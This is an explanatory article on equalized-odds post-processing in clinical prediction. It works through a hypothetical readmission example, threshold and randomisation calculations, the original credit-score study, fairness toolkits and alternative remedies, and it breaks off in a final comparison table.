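# Equalized-odds post-processing with group-specific decision thresholds, and its limits in clinical use

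## Risk scores, thresholds and unequal error rates

Equalized-odds post-processing adjusts a prediction model's decisions so that they are wrong equally often in different groups of people. It leaves the trained model as it is and changes only the rule that turns the model's output into a decision, usually by giving each group its own cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the method and tried it on American credit scores. Medicine is a natural next application because hospitals also act on cut-offs, and a single cut-off often misses more sick patients in one group than in another.

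### From a score to a decision

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a patient is to have or develop some outcome, such as a malignant tumour or a return to hospital. The decision threshold is the score at which the patient's care changes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Clinicians often recommend a threshold of 10%, above which a woman becomes a candidate for more extensive surgery. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a malignant tumour justifies. The threshold therefore reflects a medical judgement about benefit and harm, and moving it to equalise error rates between groups can conflict with that judgement.

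At a hypothetical hospital, a model predicts which patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge, and a nurse phones everyone with a score of 0.20 or more. The hospital compares 1,000 patients who have commercial insurance with 1,000 on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Insurance type is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups. Race and sex are more familiar examples.

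| | Commercial | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and readmitted (caught) | 80 | 110 |
| Not flagged but readmitted (missed) | 20 | 90 |
| Flagged but not readmitted (false alarms) | 180 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The true positive rate, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 80 of 100 in the commercial group and 110 of 200 in the Medicaid group. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 180 of 900 in the commercial group and 120 of 800 in the Medicaid group. Medicaid patients return twice as often as commercial patients, but they get fewer calls (230 compared with 260) and account for 90 of the 110 patients with the outcome whom the model fails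 to flag.

Lowering the threshold flags more patients both with and without the outcome, which raises the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second, with one point for each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score ranks patients. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

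Calibration is a separate property. When a score is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a score of 10% turn out to have the outcome. A score can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its area under the curve, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

### Three definitions of parity

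Y = 1 means that a patient has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 means that the model flags the patient, and A is the patient's group, either a or b. Three criteria recur in the literature.

Demographic parity asks for the same flag rate in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The invented hospital comes close to demographic parity, flagging 26% of one group and 23% of the other, but it misses 20% of the returning patients in one group and 45% in the other. Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity allows such gaps, because a decision-maker can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another as long as the percentages selected match. They added that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group.

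Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates and puts no condition on false positives:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The hospital fails both, and no useful rule would let it satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity together. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a group's flag rate as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate, the share of its patients who have the outcome. If both groups had the commercial group's error rates, the nurse would phone 26% of commercial patients and 32% of Medicaid patients, because the outcome is more common among Medicaid patients.

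A hospital that monitors these criteria does better to report the two rates separately. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* and judged equalized odds "inadvisable" as a metric, because a figure that merges both rates is hard to interpret. They thought the between-group differences in each rate could be informative side by side.

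The criteria became prominent through a dispute about criminal courts. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The score was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but black defendants had more false positives and white defendants more false negatives. Its developers replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, which they considered the proper test.

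In autumn 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, first posted in October 2016, showed that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot in general both correspond to the same risk in each group and give equal error rates. Hardt and colleagues, in a paper dated 11 October 2016, chose equal error rates and gave a procedure for achieving them from any existing score.

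### A loan and a flag

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" uses lending as its main example, which shaped its vocabulary. Y = 1 means that a borrower does not default, and the positive decision is a loan, which the applicant wants. Equal opportunity is attractive in this setting because it gives people who would repay the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group.

In clinical use, Y = 1 is usually the bad event, and patients may or may not want to be flagged. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (2024) observes that a prediction affects people only through a decision rule. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) sort clinical uses by whose interests are at stake. Patients want to rank high when a score rations something scarce, such as a transplant or a place in a disease-management programme, and low when it triggers screening for child abuse or involuntary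 commitment. In much of ordinary medicine, neither a high nor a low score is better for the patient, and patient and doctor both want an accurate one. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness criteria matter mainly for the rationing and coercive uses, though biased data can do harm in any use.

Many flags bring both help and burden. UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, recommends collecting urine by catheter once the estimated risk reaches 2%. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as uncomfortable. An infected child gets a diagnosis, while a child without an infection gets mostly the discomfort. Equal opportunity is measured only among infected children, so a hospital concerned about how the discomfort is distributed must also compare false positive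 rates. The invented hospital's phone call imposes little burden, so its Medicaid patients gain little from their lower false positive rate, and the 90 misses are the main concern.

### Why error rates differ, and what a threshold can repair

Suppose the score is exactly right for every patient, and each patient's readmission risk is either 10% or 40%. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 200 patients at 40% in the lower-risk group and 500 in the higher-risk group. A threshold of 0.20 flags all the patients at 40% and no others. In the lower-risk group, the model catches 80 of the 160 patients who return, a true positive rate of 0.50. In the higher-risk group, it catches 200 of 250, a rate of 0.80. The false positive rates are 0.14 and 0.40, respectively. The error rates differ because the groups have different distributions of true risk, even though the score is accurate for both.

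When two groups share one threshold on a calibrated risk score, the group with the higher base rate usually has more false positives and fewer misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the pattern holds at every common threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found the same pattern when they estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, although the estimates ranked defendants about equally well within each group (areas under the curve of 0.76 and 0.75).

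Better modelling does not generally remove a gap in error rates between groups. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found that only one of the patterns of group difference they studied guarantees equal error rates for the best possible predictor. In that pattern, the outcome is more common in one group, but patients with the outcome look the same in the data across groups, and so do patients without it. The guarantee also requires that the model ignore group membership.

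Group-specific thresholds can close a gap that comes from differing risk, but they do so by treating patients with the same risk differently. To raise the 0.50 rate described above, the nurse would have to phone some patients at 10% risk in the lower-risk group while not phoning patients at 10% risk in the other group.

The score may also rank one group's patients less accurately, perhaps because the model was trained on few of them or its inputs are less predictive for them. Hardt and colleagues saw this in their sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, where the ROC curves showed that the score predicted repayment more accurately for white borrowers than for minority groups. Changing a group's threshold only moves it along its own curve. The hospital can catch more patients in the poorly ranked group by accepting more false alarms there, which is enough for equal opportunity. For equalized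 odds, it must also limit the score's performance for the other groups to what the lowest curve allows. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

The remaining cause is a score that understates one group's risk. In the best-known clinical case, which Matos and colleagues recount, a model used health-care costs as a proxy for health needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had less access to care.

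COMPAS is miscalibrated in the opposite direction, overstating risk for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and the two-point difference persisted across the scale. Thresholds are best at correcting this kind of error, since a cut-off two points higher for women would hold both sexes to about the same standard of actual risk. If the groups' ROC curves also coincide, a case Hardt and colleagues call matching curves, two fixed thresholds equalise both error rates exactly.

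Equalized-odds post-processing depends on measuring the right outcome. If a hospital cares about patients' need for care but its records measure costs, thresholds computed from those records will equalize error rates for cost instead of need. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the observed data may not reveal this kind of bias to someone who does not already know its structure.

It is risky to infer why error rates differ between groups from the rates alone. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which the usual statistics suggest bias against red drivers, even though police search blue drivers at a lower level of suspicion (25% against 30%). This happens because guilt is easier to recognise among the blue drivers.

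Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, studied readmission models using 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In both states, Black and low-income patients had more false positives, while the models missed a larger share of the White and higher-income patients who were readmitted. Differing risk would produce this pattern in Maryland, where 12.8% of Black and 11.1% of White patients had an unplanned readmission. The models ranked Black patients by risk as well as or better than they ranked White patients, but they were less well calibrated for Black patients, so differing risk may not be the whole explanation.

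The invented hospital shows the reverse pattern. Its Medicaid patients return more often, yet they have fewer false alarms and more misses. This could happen if the model understates their risk, because low scores push both patients who will return and patients who won't below the threshold. The hospital can check by comparing scores with outcomes. Among flagged patients, 48% of those on Medicaid returned, against 31% of those with commercial insurance, so if the average score was about the same in both flagged groups, the model understates Medicaid patients' risk. This comparison can mislead if the nurse's calls prevent readmissions, because accurate scores will then look too high. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) attributes this distortion to treatment, not to the model.

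Understated risk cannot be the only problem, however, because around this threshold the score also separates returning from non-returning patients less well in the Medicaid group. If the nurse phoned a random three-quarters of the flagged commercial patients and ignored the rest, the commercial group's false positive rate would fall to 0.15 and its true positive rate to 0.60. The Medicaid group has the same false positive rate but a true positive rate of only 0.55. A lower Medicaid threshold would catch some of the 90 missed patients, but the false positive rate would be higher than the commercial group's at the same true positive rate.

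## Computing the thresholds step by step

Before choosing new thresholds, the hospital has to decide how much worse a missed readmission is than a wasted phone call. Suppose its staff count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 5. The commercial group's weighted errors currently total 20 × 5 + 180 = 280 and the Medicaid group's total 90 × 5 + 120 = 570, or 850 in all. The hospital needs these weights because parity alone is trivial to achieve, since phoning every patient, or none, satisfies equalized odds.

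Hardt and colleagues look for the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss that meets the chosen criterion. A derived predictor uses only the patient's score and group, and sometimes a random draw. It does not use the laboratory results or diagnoses behind the score. The hospital needs past scores, groups and outcomes to work out the rule, but at discharge the nurse needs only the patient's score and insurance type. Aggregate counts of the past records are enough to work out the rule, so a hospital that bought its model from a vendor can do the calculation without the training data or any knowledge of how the model works.

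### Starting from a yes/no flag

Suppose first that the hospital kept only the flags and threw the scores away. A derived rule then comes down to four probabilities, two for each group: p₁, the chance that a flagged patient gets a call, and p₀, the chance that an unflagged patient gets one. At present p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0 in both groups. Changing them changes a group's rates as follows:

new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

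new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

The first line adds up the returning patients the nurse phones, both those the model flagged and those it missed. The second line does the same for patients who do not return. Both rates, the total cost and the requirement that the groups' rates match are linear in the four probabilities. This makes the problem a linear program, a kind of optimisation that standard software solves exactly.

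The solution can also be shown on a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate. The pairs of rates that can be reached for one group fill a four-sided region. Its corners are (0, 0), where the nurse phones nobody, (1, 1), where she phones everybody, the model's own pair of rates, and the pair she would get by phoning exactly the patients the model did not flag. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so the solution must lie where the two groups' regions overlap.

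For the invented hospital, the point that meets this condition with the lowest weighted error total is (0.15, 0.55), where the Medicaid group already is. The Medicaid flags therefore stay the same, and no Medicaid patient is better off. In the commercial group, the nurse phones a random 68.3% of flagged patients and 1.7% of the rest, which lowers the true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.55. The commercial group's weighted errors now come to 45 × 5 + 135 = 360, and the total for both groups rises from 850 to 930. To find the Medicaid patients who fell just short of the threshold, the hospital needs the scores, because a yes/no flag doesn't identify them.

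### ROC curves and their hulls

With the scores, the hospital can draw each group's ROC curve from its past records. Suppose it obtains these points:

| Group and threshold | FPR | TPR | Missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, higher than now | 0.10 | 0.60 | 40 | 90 | 290 |
| Commercial, current | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20 | 180 | 280 |
| Medicaid, current | 0.15 | 0.55 | 90 | 120 | 570 |
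| Medicaid, lower | 0.30 | 0.75 | 50 | 240 | 490 |
| Medicaid, lower still | 0.36 | 0.80 | 40 | 288 | 488 |

Randomising between thresholds makes more points reachable. If the nurse used the first commercial threshold for a random half of patients and the second for the other half, the group's rates would be midway between the two points, at (0.15, 0.70). Other proportions give the rest of the straight line between them. Mixing in the rules "phone nobody" and "phone everybody" makes points below that line reachable too. The full set of reachable points is the convex hull of the ROC curve, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. Points below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are worse than guessing, so Hardt and colleagues leave them out.

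A rule that satisfies equalized odds must give every group the same pair of false positive and true positive rates, and that point must lie within every group's hull. The achievable points are therefore those in the intersection of the hulls. The upper-left edge of this intersection is the ROC curve for equalized-odds rules, and at each false positive rate it matches the lowest of the groups' curves.

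A single fixed threshold per group satisfies equalized odds only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the two ends, or they may cross at a point with a poor balance of misses and false alarms. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a rule without randomness satisfies equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, even if it uses every available feature. If randomness is allowed, a rule that does better than guessing exists under mild conditions.

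In the example, the commercial hull lies above the Medicaid hull all the way along. At a false positive rate of 0.30, for instance, the commercial group can reach a true positive rate of 0.825 and the Medicaid group only 0.75. The menu is therefore the Medicaid hull. Because the cost is linear, a corner of that hull is always among the cheapest points, and the hospital only has to compare corners. The two groups together contain 1,700 patients who do not return and 300 who do, so a shared point costs

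1,700 × FPR + 5 × 300 × (1 − TPR)

- At (0.15, 0.55), the cost is 255 + 675 = 930.
- At (0.30, 0.75), the cost is 510 + 375 = 885.
- At (0.36, 0.80), the cost is 612 + 300 = 912.

Phoning nobody would cost 1,500 and phoning everybody 1,700. The best equalized-odds rule therefore puts both groups at (0.30, 0.75). It costs less than the 930 achievable with the flags alone, but more than the hospital's original 850.

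The best operating point is sensitive to the weight given to a miss. If a miss counted as four false alarms, (0.15, 0.55) would have the lowest weighted error total, at 795 against 810 for the runner-up. If it counted as seven, (0.36, 0.80) would be lowest, at 1,032 against 1,035. The staff must settle the weight first, since a modest disagreement about it can move the Medicaid group's true positive rate anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80.

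When a score takes very many values, the corners of the hull are hard to list. Hardt and colleagues then use ternary search, which evaluates the loss at two points inside an interval, discards the end that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) instead treats each group's hull as a polygon computed from the records, which makes the problem a linear program again.

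### Equal opportunity needs one threshold per group

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate but lets their false positive rates differ. Once the hospital chooses a true positive rate between 0 and 1, each group can reach it with a single fixed threshold, provided the group's ROC curve has no jumps. This avoids randomizing decisions, and the group whose patients the model ranks better does not have to give up accuracy.

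At a true positive rate of 0.80, the commercial group's threshold stays the same. Lowering the Medicaid threshold until the nurse phones 160 of the 200 returning patients moves that group to (0.36, 0.80). Trying other true positive rates confirms that 0.80 gives the lowest total. At 0.75, for example, the total would be 772.5 if the commercial curve is straight between its known points.

| Rule | Commercial cost | Medicaid cost | Total | Calls |
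|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 20 × 5 + 180 = 280 | 90 × 5 + 120 = 570 | 850 | 490 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 × 5 + 180 = 280 | 40 × 5 + 288 = 488 | 768 | 708 |
| Equalized odds | 25 × 5 + 270 = 395 | 50 × 5 + 240 = 490 | 885 | 735 |

The fairness requirement saves money here because the old threshold was wrong for Medicaid patients. If a miss is as costly as five false alarms, a call is worthwhile whenever the patient's risk is above one in six (16.7%). Moving the Medicaid group from (0.15, 0.55) to (0.30, 0.75) adds 160 patients, all with scores below 0.20, and 40 of them (25%) return. The score therefore understates their risk, and the nurse should already have been phoning them. The next step down adds 58 patients, of whom 10 return (17.2%), just above the rate that justifies a call. The lowest total cost the hospital could reach with any rule based on these thresholds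 is 768, with or without a parity requirement. If the old threshold had already been right for both groups, equal opportunity could only have raised the cost.

The hospital's weighted error total is 117 higher under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, and almost all of the difference falls on commercial patients. The nurse makes 27 more calls but misses 15 more patients who return. Medicaid patients get fewer needless calls (240 compared with 288), but ten more of those who return get no call. This leaves the Medicaid group very slightly worse off, with a weighted total of 490 instead of 488. Both rules also require the nurse to have time for over 200 extra calls.

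### How a coin moves a group inside its curve

The Medicaid group reaches (0.30, 0.75) with an ordinary threshold. For the commercial group that point lies below the curve, and the hospital has to make the decisions worse on purpose. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, give a formula for doing this by mixing a threshold rule with a coin. Let λ be the share of patients whom the coin decides and p the chance that the coin gives them a call. Starting from the current commercial threshold, the two rates have to satisfy

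(1 − λ) × 0.20 + λp = 0.30

(1 − λ) × 0.80 + λp = 0.75

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (1 − λ) × 0.60 = 0.45, so λ is 0.25. Then λp is 0.15 and p is 0.60. The nurse ignores the score for a random quarter of commercial patients and calls each of them with probability 0.60.

On average, the threshold is still used for 75 of the 100 returning patients and flags 60 of them. The coin is used for the other 25 and flags 15, bringing the total to the target of 75. Among the 900 patients who do not return, the threshold produces 135 false alarms from 675 patients and the coin produces 135 from the other 225, for a total of 270.

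A commercial patient with a score of 0.20 or more has a 90% chance of a call, whether the score is 0.21 or 0.90. A commercial patient with a lower score has a 15% chance. These odds apply only to commercial patients, and a Medicaid patient below the Medicaid threshold has no chance of a call. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that when the randomization differs between groups, a person in one group has no access to the random odds offered in another.

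The hospital could also reach the point with a version Hardt and colleagues describe, which uses two thresholds per group. Patients above the upper threshold always get a positive decision, patients below the lower one never do, and a coin decides for those in between. If the commercial curve runs straight between its two known points, the hospital could raise the upper threshold until it gives rates of about (0.148, 0.696) and set the lower one at zero. Every patient above the upper threshold would then get a call, and everyone below it would have an 18% chance of one. The group's error rates would be the same as before, but decisions for the highest-risk patients would no longer depend on chance.

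The quarter-and-60% rule changes about 137 of the 1,000 commercial decisions on average, with 26 flagged patients losing their call and 111 unflagged patients gaining one. The two-threshold version changes about 179. When there is such a choice of rules, Jiang and Dobriban suggest picking the one that changes the fewest decisions. They tested this on COMPAS and on US census income data, limiting the gaps between groups in the flag rate, both error rates and the precision of flags to roughly 0.05. The added randomness changed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the census data. Meeting so many criteria at once still reduced accuracy, from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the census data.

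A hospital whose clinicians object to giving or withholding care at random can accept a small gap between the groups instead. Cruz and Hardt add a slack r to the problem, which lets the groups' true positive rates differ by up to r, and their false positive rates by up to r as well. In one of their examples, a slack of 0.05 was enough to remove all randomisation, because every group could move back onto the edge of its own hull. The invented hospital needs a larger slack. At 0.05, its best total is 815, and the commercial group still sits slightly inside its curve. At 0.10, the commercial group can return to (0.20, 0.80) while the Medicaid group stays at (0.30, 0.75). The hospital then has two fixed thresholds, no randomisation and a total of 770, only 2 above the lowest possible. Going from a gap of 0.10 to exact equality would raise the total by 115.

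### What the method guarantees

A score is Bayes optimal if it equals the true probability of the outcome given everything recorded about the patient, including the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with such a score, some rule based only on the score and group performs as well as the best equalized-odds rule of any kind, including rules that use the rest of the patient's data. The same holds for equal opportunity.

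The proof starts with any rule that uses the full record and constructs a second rule that uses only the score, the group and some randomness. For each patient, the second rule draws a substitute record at random from patients with the same score and group, and applies the original rule to it. If the score is the true probability, the rest of the record adds no information about whether the patient will return, so the second rule makes each kind of error as often in each group as the original does. It therefore has the same expected loss and meets the same parity criterion.

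Real scores are not Bayes optimal, so the authors also bound the damage. Write R* for the ideal score and R̂ for the one the hospital has. Then

expected loss from R̂ ≤ expected loss from R* + 2√2 × d(R̂, R*)

where both losses are those of the best equalized-odds rules that each score allows. The distance d is the conditional Kolmogorov distance. To find it, fix a group, an outcome and a threshold, and compare the share of those patients whom each score places above the threshold. The distance is the largest difference over all groups, both outcomes and all thresholds. Put more simply, it is the most by which the two scores' true or false positive rates ever disagree at the same threshold.

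The factor 2√2, about 2.83, comes from three steps. If both rates can be off by d, a point on the ROC plot can be off by √2 × d, by Pythagoras' theorem. Finding one point that every group can reach increases this to 2d. Converting distance on the plot into loss multiplies it by another √2, provided the loss from any single error is at most 1.

The bound gives little practical assurance. Suppose the hospital's score is within 0.05 of ideal. A miss costs 5, so the bound is multiplied by 5, and over 2,000 patients it allows an extra cost of 2.83 × 0.05 × 5 × 2,000, or about 1,414. The actual total cost under equalized odds is 885. Using the hospital's own base rates in the same proof lowers the bound to about 227, which is still about a quarter of that total. The hospital also cannot measure its score's distance from the ideal score, because it does not know the ideal score. Moreover, the distance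 includes errors that do not affect the solution. A score equal to half the ideal score for every patient would be far from ideal by this measure, but it would have the same ROC curve and therefore give the same solution.

The guarantee also only compares the result with other rules that satisfy the same criterion. Hardt and colleagues warn that the result may still be poor in absolute terms or much worse than the original predictor. Cruz and Hardt add that the theorem concerns scores close to optimal in squared error, and that other researchers have constructed counterexamples for some other losses. Tang and Zhang prove that a model trained on all the features with equalized odds as a constraint can do at least as well as post-processing, and potentially better. This is compatible with the theorem because training under the constraint does better only when the score has lost relevant information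 that the features still hold, and a Bayes-optimal score retains all the relevant information.

These steps assume that the groups' true rates are known. Hardt and colleagues explicitly set sampling error aside, a choice that is easier to defend with hundreds of thousands of credit records than with the 100 readmissions in the hospital's commercial group.

### The credit-score study

Those credit records were the authors' own test of the method. The 301,536 scores came from the credit bureau TransUnion, and the borrowers fell into four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A borrower counted as in default after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The authors imagined a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default. A bad loan then costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as turning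 away a good borrower. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under each of several rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same, and equal approval rates among people who would default | 80.2% |
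| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost 19.8%, because the lender could no longer take advantage of the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. It also made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

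The lender's race-blind rule was already close to the most profitable one, so parity had no misplaced threshold to correct and only lowered profit. In the invented hospital, the shared threshold was badly placed for one group, and equal opportunity corrected it. Whether a real hospital gains or loses depends on which of these situations it is in, and the credit percentages do little to show that. They also measure the lender's profit, and the thresholds were not tested on borrowers outside the data used to set them.

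Hardt and colleagues see the loss from these fairness constraints partly as a benefit. Under a race-blind rule, a lender has little reason to learn how to assess a small group accurately. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, so the lender has a reason to improve them. Equalized odds strengthens this incentive, because a low ROC curve for even a small group limits the results for every group. In a hospital, though, patients bear part of the loss until somebody improves the model.

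### What the software computes

Two open-source Python toolkits implement the method, but they solve different problems. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer works from scores. EqOddsPostprocessing, in IBM's AIF360, solves the linear program in four variables. According to AIF360's documentation, it finds probabilities with which to change output labels.

| | Fairlearn | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|
| Input for setting the rule | Scores (or labels), outcomes, group | Yes/no labels, outcomes, group |
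| Number of groups | Several | Two, "privileged" and "unprivileged" |
| Criteria | Equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and others | Equalized odds |
| Goal under equalized odds | Accuracy or balanced accuracy | Highest TPR minus FPR |
| Needed for each new patient | Model inputs and group | Yes/no label and group |

Fairlearn's user guide uses hospital readmissions among patients with diabetes as an example. To equalize true positive rates for women and men, the tool flags women with scores above 0.110 and flags those between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 37%. For men the threshold is 0.104, with randomization in a very narrow range just below it. In theory this goal, called equal opportunity, does not require randomization, but real records yield a limited number of thresholds, so matching the rates exactly usually means randomizing between two neighbouring ones.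 Version 0.13 added a tolerance that permits a small gap between the groups' rates, but Fairlearn does not support it for equalized odds.

The guide's equalized-odds example, with race as the sensitive attribute, uses far more randomness. The model ranks Asian patients most accurately, so their ROC curve must be lowered the most. The tool ignores the score for 44.5% of them and flags 51.1% of those at random. An Asian patient therefore has about a 23% chance of being flagged however low the score, and at most about a 78% chance however high. The tool decides at random for 7.1% of white patients and for none in the group labelled "Other". Patients whose race is unknown form a separate group with its own thresholds, which is one way to handle the tool's inability to make a decision without a group. Fairlearn cautions that a fixed chance of a positive prediction regardless of the patient's features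 is unacceptable in some applications. It describes the effect as "leveling down", in which the better-off group loses and the worse-off group gains nothing.

Neither tool lets the user set how heavily to weight a miss relative to a false alarm under equalized odds. Fairlearn maximizes accuracy by default, and the most accurate equalized-odds rule for the invented hospital is to phone nobody, which is right for 85% of patients but misses all 300 readmissions. Maximizing balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, happens to give (0.30, 0.75), the same answer as counting a miss as five false alarms. At the hospital's base rate, balanced accuracy implicitly counts a miss as 1,700/300, or about 5.7, false alarms, which is close enough to five to select the same corner.

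IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) minimises the sum of each group's false positive rate minus its true positive rate. Given the hospital's current flags, it would return (0.15, 0.55), the solution that costs 930 and changes nothing for Medicaid patients. A hospital that has put specific costs on each kind of error would do better with error_parity, the package that Cruz and Hardt released with their paper. error_parity's *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* describes separate settings for the cost of a false positive and of a false negative. The package also lets users relax equalized odds. When a target point still requires randomness, it combines at most two thresholds and, if necessary, a purely random classifier.

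Fairlearn and AIF360 also randomize differently. Fairlearn makes a separate random draw for each patient. AIF360 takes a batch of patients, multiplies the number of flagged patients in a group by the share it has to change, rounds down, and changes that many labels. This works well in a batch of 1,000. But if the hospital submits patients one at a time as they go home, any share below 100% rounds down to zero, and AIF360 returns every flag unchanged.

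## Comparing thresholds with recalibration, retraining and other adjustments

A team whose model misses more patients in one group can improve the data, retrain the model, correct the scores or change the decision rule. Many hospitals buy their models from a vendor, which rules out some of these remedies.

### The remedies and the access they need

Hardt and colleagues prioritize better data and features because only a better score can raise a group's ROC curve. The invented hospital might add missed appointments to the model's inputs, or count readmissions to other hospitals, which its own records omit. Either change would require the training data and the ability to retrain the model.

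Reweighing keeps the same data but gives each training record a weight, so that the outcome becomes equally common in every group. The weight for a patient in group a with outcome y is

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

At the hospital, half the patients are on Medicaid, 15% of all patients return, and 10% of all patients are Medicaid patients who return. Under reweighing, each returning Medicaid patient therefore counts as 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.75 of a record, and each returning commercial patient as 1.5. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 15%. A model trained on these weights would tend to give Medicaid patients lower scores than one trained on the raw records, which is the wrong change for a hospital whose model already understates their risk. Reweighing makes more sense when a model flags too many patients in the higher-risk group.

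Constrained training adds the parity criterion to model training as a constraint. A common version, exponentiated gradient reduction, minimises the prediction loss L(f) subject to |gₖ(f)| ≤ ε, where each gₖ is a gap between groups in some error rate and ε is the largest gap the team will accept. The algorithm trains a model, measures the gaps, reweights the training records to penalise any gap that is still too large, and trains again. The final predictor chooses at random among the models from different rounds, so its decisions can also depend on chance. The team needs the training data, group labels and control of the training algorithm, but the finished model can make decisions without knowing a patient's group.

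Recalibration within groups corrects the scale of the score but not the ranking of patients. The team compares scores with outcomes in each group, replaces each score with the outcome frequency observed at that score, and applies one risk threshold to everyone. If the correction keeps patients in the same order, the result is equivalent to group-specific thresholds on the old scores. However, recalibration aims for the same actual risk at the cut-off rather than the same error rates. The two aims happen to coincide at the invented hospital. With a cut-off at the break-even risk of 16.7%, recalibrated scores would move the Medicaid group to (0.36, 0.80) and leave the commercial group at (0.20, 0.80), which is the equal-opportunity rule. When the groups' true risks differ, recalibration usually leaves a gap in error rates.

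Reject option classification changes only the decisions near the cut-off, where the model is least certain. Inside a band around the cut-off, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. With a band from 0.15 to 0.25, the nurse would phone Medicaid patients who score 0.15 or more and commercial patients only if they score above 0.25. The method therefore amounts to two group-specific thresholds, one at each edge of the band, with no randomization.

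Calibrated equalized odds keeps the score calibrated but equalizes only one kind of error, because an imperfect calibrated score generally cannot equalize both when base rates differ. In the group with fewer errors, it replaces a random share of patients' scores with the group's base rate. To match the Medicaid group's miss rate at the nurse's threshold, the hospital would have to replace about 31% of commercial patients' scores with their base rate of 10%. None of those patients would get a call, the commercial true positive rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.55, and no Medicaid patient would benefit. The method also assumes that the score is already calibrated in both groups, and the hospital's is not.

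| Remedy | What changes | What the team needs | Possible with a vendor's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data or features | The score | Training data, new inputs, retraining | Only by the vendor |
| Reweighing | Weights of training records | Training data with groups, retraining | Only by the vendor |
| Constrained training | The learning algorithm | Training data with groups, control of training | Only by the vendor |
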